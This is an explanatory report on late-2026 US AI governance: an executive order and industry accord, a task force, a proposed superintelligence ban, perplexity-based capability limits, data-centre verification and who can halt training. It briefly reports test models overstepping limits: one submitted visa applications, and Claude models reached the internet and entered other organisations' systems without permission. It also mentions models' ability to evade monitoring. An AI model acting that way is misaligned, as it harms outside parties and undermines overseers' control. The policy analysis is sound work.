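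On 29 September Trump signed an executive order and an agreement with six AI companies. The order requires federal officials to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president's science adviser has 60 days from the order to draft a legal definition. Existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now, as Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* The order therefore requires nothing of any company.

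Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far outperforms the best people, and proposals to ban or limit it depend on that meaning. If official documents also use the word for a customer service chatbot, they could complicate regulation, because anyone drafting such a law would have to explain which kind of system it covers.

The agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has more substance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies with frontier models:

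1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including the danger that it will help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks or break into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

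The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". Microsoft and Amazon, two of the biggest builders of data centres, are not among the six signatories.

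Vaccine trials in 2020 had similar layers, with company safety staff and independent monitoring boards, but they also had the FDA, which could keep a product off the market. Under the accord, an outside auditor who finds that a company's controls have failed reports to the company's own board, and nobody else has to act. A public promise can still carry weight, as the vaccine makers' pledge of September 2020 did. The companies promised to seek approval only after large trials that met the requirements of regulators such as the FDA, so an outside body could tell whether they had kept the pledge. Nobody can yet tell whether an AI company has kept a promise to have "independent" audits, because the accord leaves much open about who chooses the auditors and what they may see.

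The administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. The vice president praised this approach, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. But the industry accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

### The Super Intelligence Force

CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that Trump announced a task force five days later, on 4 October. Four officials lead it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence, is a vice chair. The others are Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made head of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025, and Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who took over the government's personnel office that year.

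*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on 15 October. It then had until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Its leaders commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working group on the September accord.

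Michael's job is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told the companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

Despite the blunt warning, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. For now it depends mainly on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government. That gives it some influence, because Michael's department showed in its dispute with Anthropic that it can cut off a supplier.

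Incident reports would nonetheless give officials early notice of trouble from inside the programme, which Congress lacked in 1943. It is less certain that officials can act on it in time. If the trend that *TasteVal* found continued, then over the task force's 120 days the best models would become about two and a half times as efficient at using research compute.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

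Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Unlike the accord, it would bind companies whether or not they agreed to it, but Congress has not passed it.

The list of precursors is the most useful part of the bill and the easiest to attack. The law has to name early signs of superintelligence because a ban on the finished system alone would come too late. But capable models already show some of the abilities that worry people, and *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argued that the bill would reach systems now in use. In November Casar named a narrower measure as a priority for the next Congress: a ban on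 recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. That target is more precise, but AI already writes most of the leading companies' code, so legislators would have to decide how much human involvement is enough.

Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December, Newsweek reported. State legislatures may move sooner than Congress. On 7 December, Californian legislators introduced two bills, AB 1 and SB 27. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed them in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* but warned that both still needed work.

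### A limit measured by perplexity

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They wrote that they would rather never build it than give up humanity's control over its future. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

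A limit needs a measure, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested one eight days earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. The model learns to do this in pretraining, the first stage of training, by predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across an enormous amount of text.

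Suppose a test text has two tokens. The model gave the correct first token a probability of 1/2 and the correct second token a probability of 1/4. Researchers take the natural logarithm of each probability, average the results and reverse the sign:

Log-perplexity = −(ln 1/2 + ln 1/4) ÷ 2 = (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2 = 1.04

Perplexity = e^1.04 = 2.83

The model's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave both correct tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower scores are better. Engineers usually quote the log-perplexity, which they also call the loss.

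OpenAI tests its models on internal computer code that it keeps out of their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the results. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and the model that produced the mathematics, so a limit on perplexity would have to be set in hundredths.

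Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If companies set it at a loss of 0.70, an invented figure, no company would pretrain a model below that loss until the company could monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

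Perplexity would reflect improvements that a limit on compute would miss. Governments have usually thought of limiting compute, but a company that trains more efficiently can build a stronger model with the same chips. An employee of METR, which times AI models on software tasks, made this point in a comment reproduced by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Publishing the scores also put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because rivals can now see its progress more clearly.

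But nobody can use the scores to predict which abilities will appear at which level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted where the abilities would appear. Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

### Anthropic's reply

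Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most serious problem is that it misses everything models learn after pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its training rewards success. Models learn much of what they know about solving scientific problems and writing software at this stage. Anthropic has its own index of overall capability, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, presents alongside OpenAI's losses.

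| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, capability rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss of the four models but ranked third in capability. Three of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

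Mowshowitz finds the same pattern over a longer period, with pretraining changing little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress of those years. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit on loss would restrict companies more now than it would have then.

Kaplan also objects that companies could shift the number through their choice of training data or test format, and that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning. "That may be a more dangerous path," he warns, quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

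These objections defeat a limit based on loss alone, but by Kaplan's own account Pachocki wanted each company to adopt common limits "based on loss and other measurements". Kaplan would add measures of overall capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research. The two men largely agree on the kind of scheme they want but disagree about how much loss should count in it.

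Comparing companies is harder. Each tests its models on its own private code, so the slopes of the curves are comparable but the loss values are not. A loss of 0.70 at OpenAI might correspond to 0.60 or 0.80 at Anthropic. An outside body could test every company's models on the same secret text and score them per character, because companies divide text into tokens differently. That would make the scores more comparable, although a model trained mostly on code would still have an advantage on a code test.

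### Checking an agreement at the data centre

According to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's two essays proposes outside checks, while Kaplan's post suggests evaluators who work inside the companies. Such evaluators might be enough for an agreement among American firms. Rival governments would be unlikely to trust each other's evaluators, so they would need evidence from the machines, which inspections might provide.

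1. Governments register large stocks of advanced chips, using sales records from the few companies that make them. Satellite images and electricity use help inspectors find undeclared sites.
2. Devices at a registered data centre record how much computing the chips do and how much data they exchange. Pretraining keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, whereas a chip that serves customers can work in a much smaller group.
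3. The operator declares each large training run and deposits a digital fingerprint of the model at regular intervals. Later, inspectors choose a short stretch at random and repeat it on a machine they trust. If the result doesn't match the fingerprint, the declaration was false.
4. For a limit on capability, inspectors also run agreed tests on the finished model inside the data centre, so that no copy has to leave the building.

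Each step has some technical basis, but rival governments have never run such a system against someone determined to cheat. Repeating a calculation on different hardware can give slightly different results, so inspectors need to allow a margin of error too small to hide fraud. Smuggled chips would not be in the register, and better algorithms would let smaller hidden sites do more.

Reinforcement learning may be the biggest gap in monitoring. Much of the computing in this stage is used to generate millions of attempts at a task, which looks similar to generating answers for customers. The instruments most likely to detect a large pretraining run could therefore miss the kind of training that Kaplan expects a limit on loss to encourage. Inspectors would have to see what the chips were calculating as well as how busy they were.

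That would expose trade secrets and perhaps military ones, a problem that also troubled the negotiations over the Baruch Plan. Engineers may be able to reduce this exposure with sealed equipment that shows only whether an operator has kept a rule, but both sides would then have to trust the equipment. Baker's cautious view was that verification might become manageable if the methods are ready in time, and that still seems about right.

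An agreement among American companies to slow down could also violate competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce. Pachocki's version, in which each company adopts the limits individually, may be partly meant to avoid this, but a joint slowdown would be much safer legally for the companies if the government explicitly approved it.

### Models that stay inside the company

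Capability limits and audits matter most for unreleased models. In November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, 2026). According to the report, many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

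Holding back a release gives less protection than it seems to, because models can reach outside systems while they are still being tested. Mascellino counts four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests. The model that applied for visas was also a test model.

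METR has had the best outside view so far. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material, and it could freely state its main conclusions about risk.

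This was a much better inspection than Albert Engel's two days at Oak Ridge with Groves as his guide. METR's staff understood the work, saw confidential evidence and could say publicly what was missing. Anthropic's reason for the cuts was also reasonable, since publishing methods that speed up AI research would defeat the purpose of a slowdown. But readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert opinion would be useful. A public body with access to the full text could provide one without helping Anthropic's competitors.

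Anthropic has begun to publish some figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These cover much of what an outsider would want to know, but Anthropic chooses the definitions, and the figures don't cover other companies.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed a simpler remedy, which is to require companies to release a model publicly before using it for their own AI research. Outsiders could then test every model used to build the next generation. Mowshowitz understands the motive but fears that the incentives would be too perverse, because a company that wanted to use a dangerous model internally would have a reason to release it to everyone. Giving outside evaluators early access avoids that problem but relies on a few people the company chooses.

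### Who can say stop

Chief executives have the most immediate power. Gibbons compares it to the president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch. The comparison fits in one respect, because the people affected have no say in either case.

But the comparison exaggerates a chief executive's freedom. A launch order takes minutes, while releasing a model takes months of work by people who can object, resign or talk to reporters. The president has sole authority only over the use of nuclear weapons, and Congress decides how many to pay for. With AI, the dangerous step may be a training run or an internal experiment, and there may be no single order that anyone could refuse. A president who declines to launch prevents any American launch, but a company that holds back leaves its rivals free to continue.

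OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within a week after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him but could not keep the company together afterwards. The accord's board committees would at least receive regular reports from auditors, which directors could use as evidence when putting a safety case to the staff. Directors would still answer to investors. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a share sale set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would put off its own sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he expected public shareholders to make such decisions harder.

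Courts can stop a company only if someone with the right to sue shows that it has broken or is about to break a law. They are well suited to deciding contract disputes and awarding damages after an accident. Unless a legislature makes it illegal to train a model that its developers cannot control, judges have little basis for stopping a company from training one.

Congress could pass such a law, and no other American institution has such wide authority. But it lacks a power that it had, at least on paper, over the Manhattan Project. In 1944 the project could not have continued for long without new appropriations, so a fully informed Congress might have stopped it by refusing the money. The AI companies pay for their own data centres, so Congress now has to agree on a rule and get it past the president, which is much harder than withholding funds.

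Trump does not want to stop the AI companies in 2026, and this is a greater obstacle to a halt in training than the legal limits on his power. He could slow AI development through export controls, federal contracts and pressure on the companies, but it is doubtful whether he could order them to stop training. Truman tested a similar power in April 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Two months later the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he needed authority from Congress. A president facing an AI emergency might get further than Truman did by relying on emergency laws passed since then. The companies would probably obey the order at first and then challenge it in court.

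### The case against slowing down

The most straightforward objection is that delay would postpone AI's benefits. Trump expects AI to eclipse the Industrial Revolution, but even people who doubt that can point to specific benefits. OpenAI's model with a loss of 0.76 produced important new mathematics, and a rule against models with a loss below 0.80 would have excluded it. If later models would have found medicines, patients would die during the delay, as some did during the three weeks the FDA took to decide on Pfizer's vaccine.

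Supporters of a limit can answer that people could keep using existing models, which have yet to deliver most of their benefits, and that the benefits of later models would only be delayed. The strength of this answer depends on how long the delay lasts. OpenAI's limits would rise once companies could monitor their models well enough. A year's delay for extra safety research would be a small loss compared with a serious risk of extinction. But if nobody ever finds an adequate way to monitor the models, the limit becomes a permanent ban, and its supporters should be willing to defend it as one.

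Opponents also argue that China would overtake the United States. Chinese models are only some months behind, so a long American pause could erase the lead. A pause shorter than the lead would do little harm, and it might slow the followers too, because they learn partly from American products. For a longer pause the objection is sound, and the answer has to be either an agreement that includes China or a rule that lifts the limit when a rival passes the United States. Such a rule would depend on intelligence about the rival, which can be wrong. In 1958 the Air Force would have invoked it by citing several hundred Soviet missiles that did not exist.

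A third objection is that the measures don't track danger directly. The FDA's trials counted cases of Covid, which the vaccine was supposed to prevent, whereas perplexity is at best a clue to whether a model is dangerous. A company whose model fell below the limit might wrongly assume that the model was safe. Several measures together would be harder to evade if a bad result on any one of them were enough to stop the work, but they would also produce more false alarms, and companies would press for exceptions. Imperfect tests can still be worth having if the alternative is to let each company decide alone, after it has built a model, whether the result is acceptable.

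Tooze described the suspicion that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that protect their own position. Expensive audits could burden smaller firms. But a ceiling on capability would restrict the leaders first and give everyone else time to catch up, so it would be a poor way to protect the leaders' position. The suspicion is more plausible for rules that the leaders write and enforce themselves, because they could set the ceiling just above the models they already have.
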